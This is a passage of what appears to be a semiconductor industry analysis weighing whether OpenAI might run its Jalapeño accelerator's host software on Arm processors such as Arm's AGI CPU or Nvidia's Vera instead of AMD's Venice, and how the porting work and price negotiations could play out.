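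Neither Arm nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly that the AGI CPU will host a future OpenAI accelerator. An order from OpenAI would not confirm that it will, because OpenAI could use the processors to run agents' tools, as it may be doing with Vera.

The main work in moving to Arm would be rebuilding and testing OpenAI's host software. This would probably take less effort than for an ordinary GPU server, because the gigakernel leaves less for the host to do. OpenAI also has a head start, since Nvidia's Grace and Vera systems already require Arm software.

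Most of that work would carry over from one Arm processor to another. Once OpenAI had Jalapeño's software running on either Vera or the AGI CPU, it could test the other with much less effort. AMD's advantage from x86 would then largely disappear. Even if OpenAI never switched, it could use the alternatives to negotiate a lower price for Venice.
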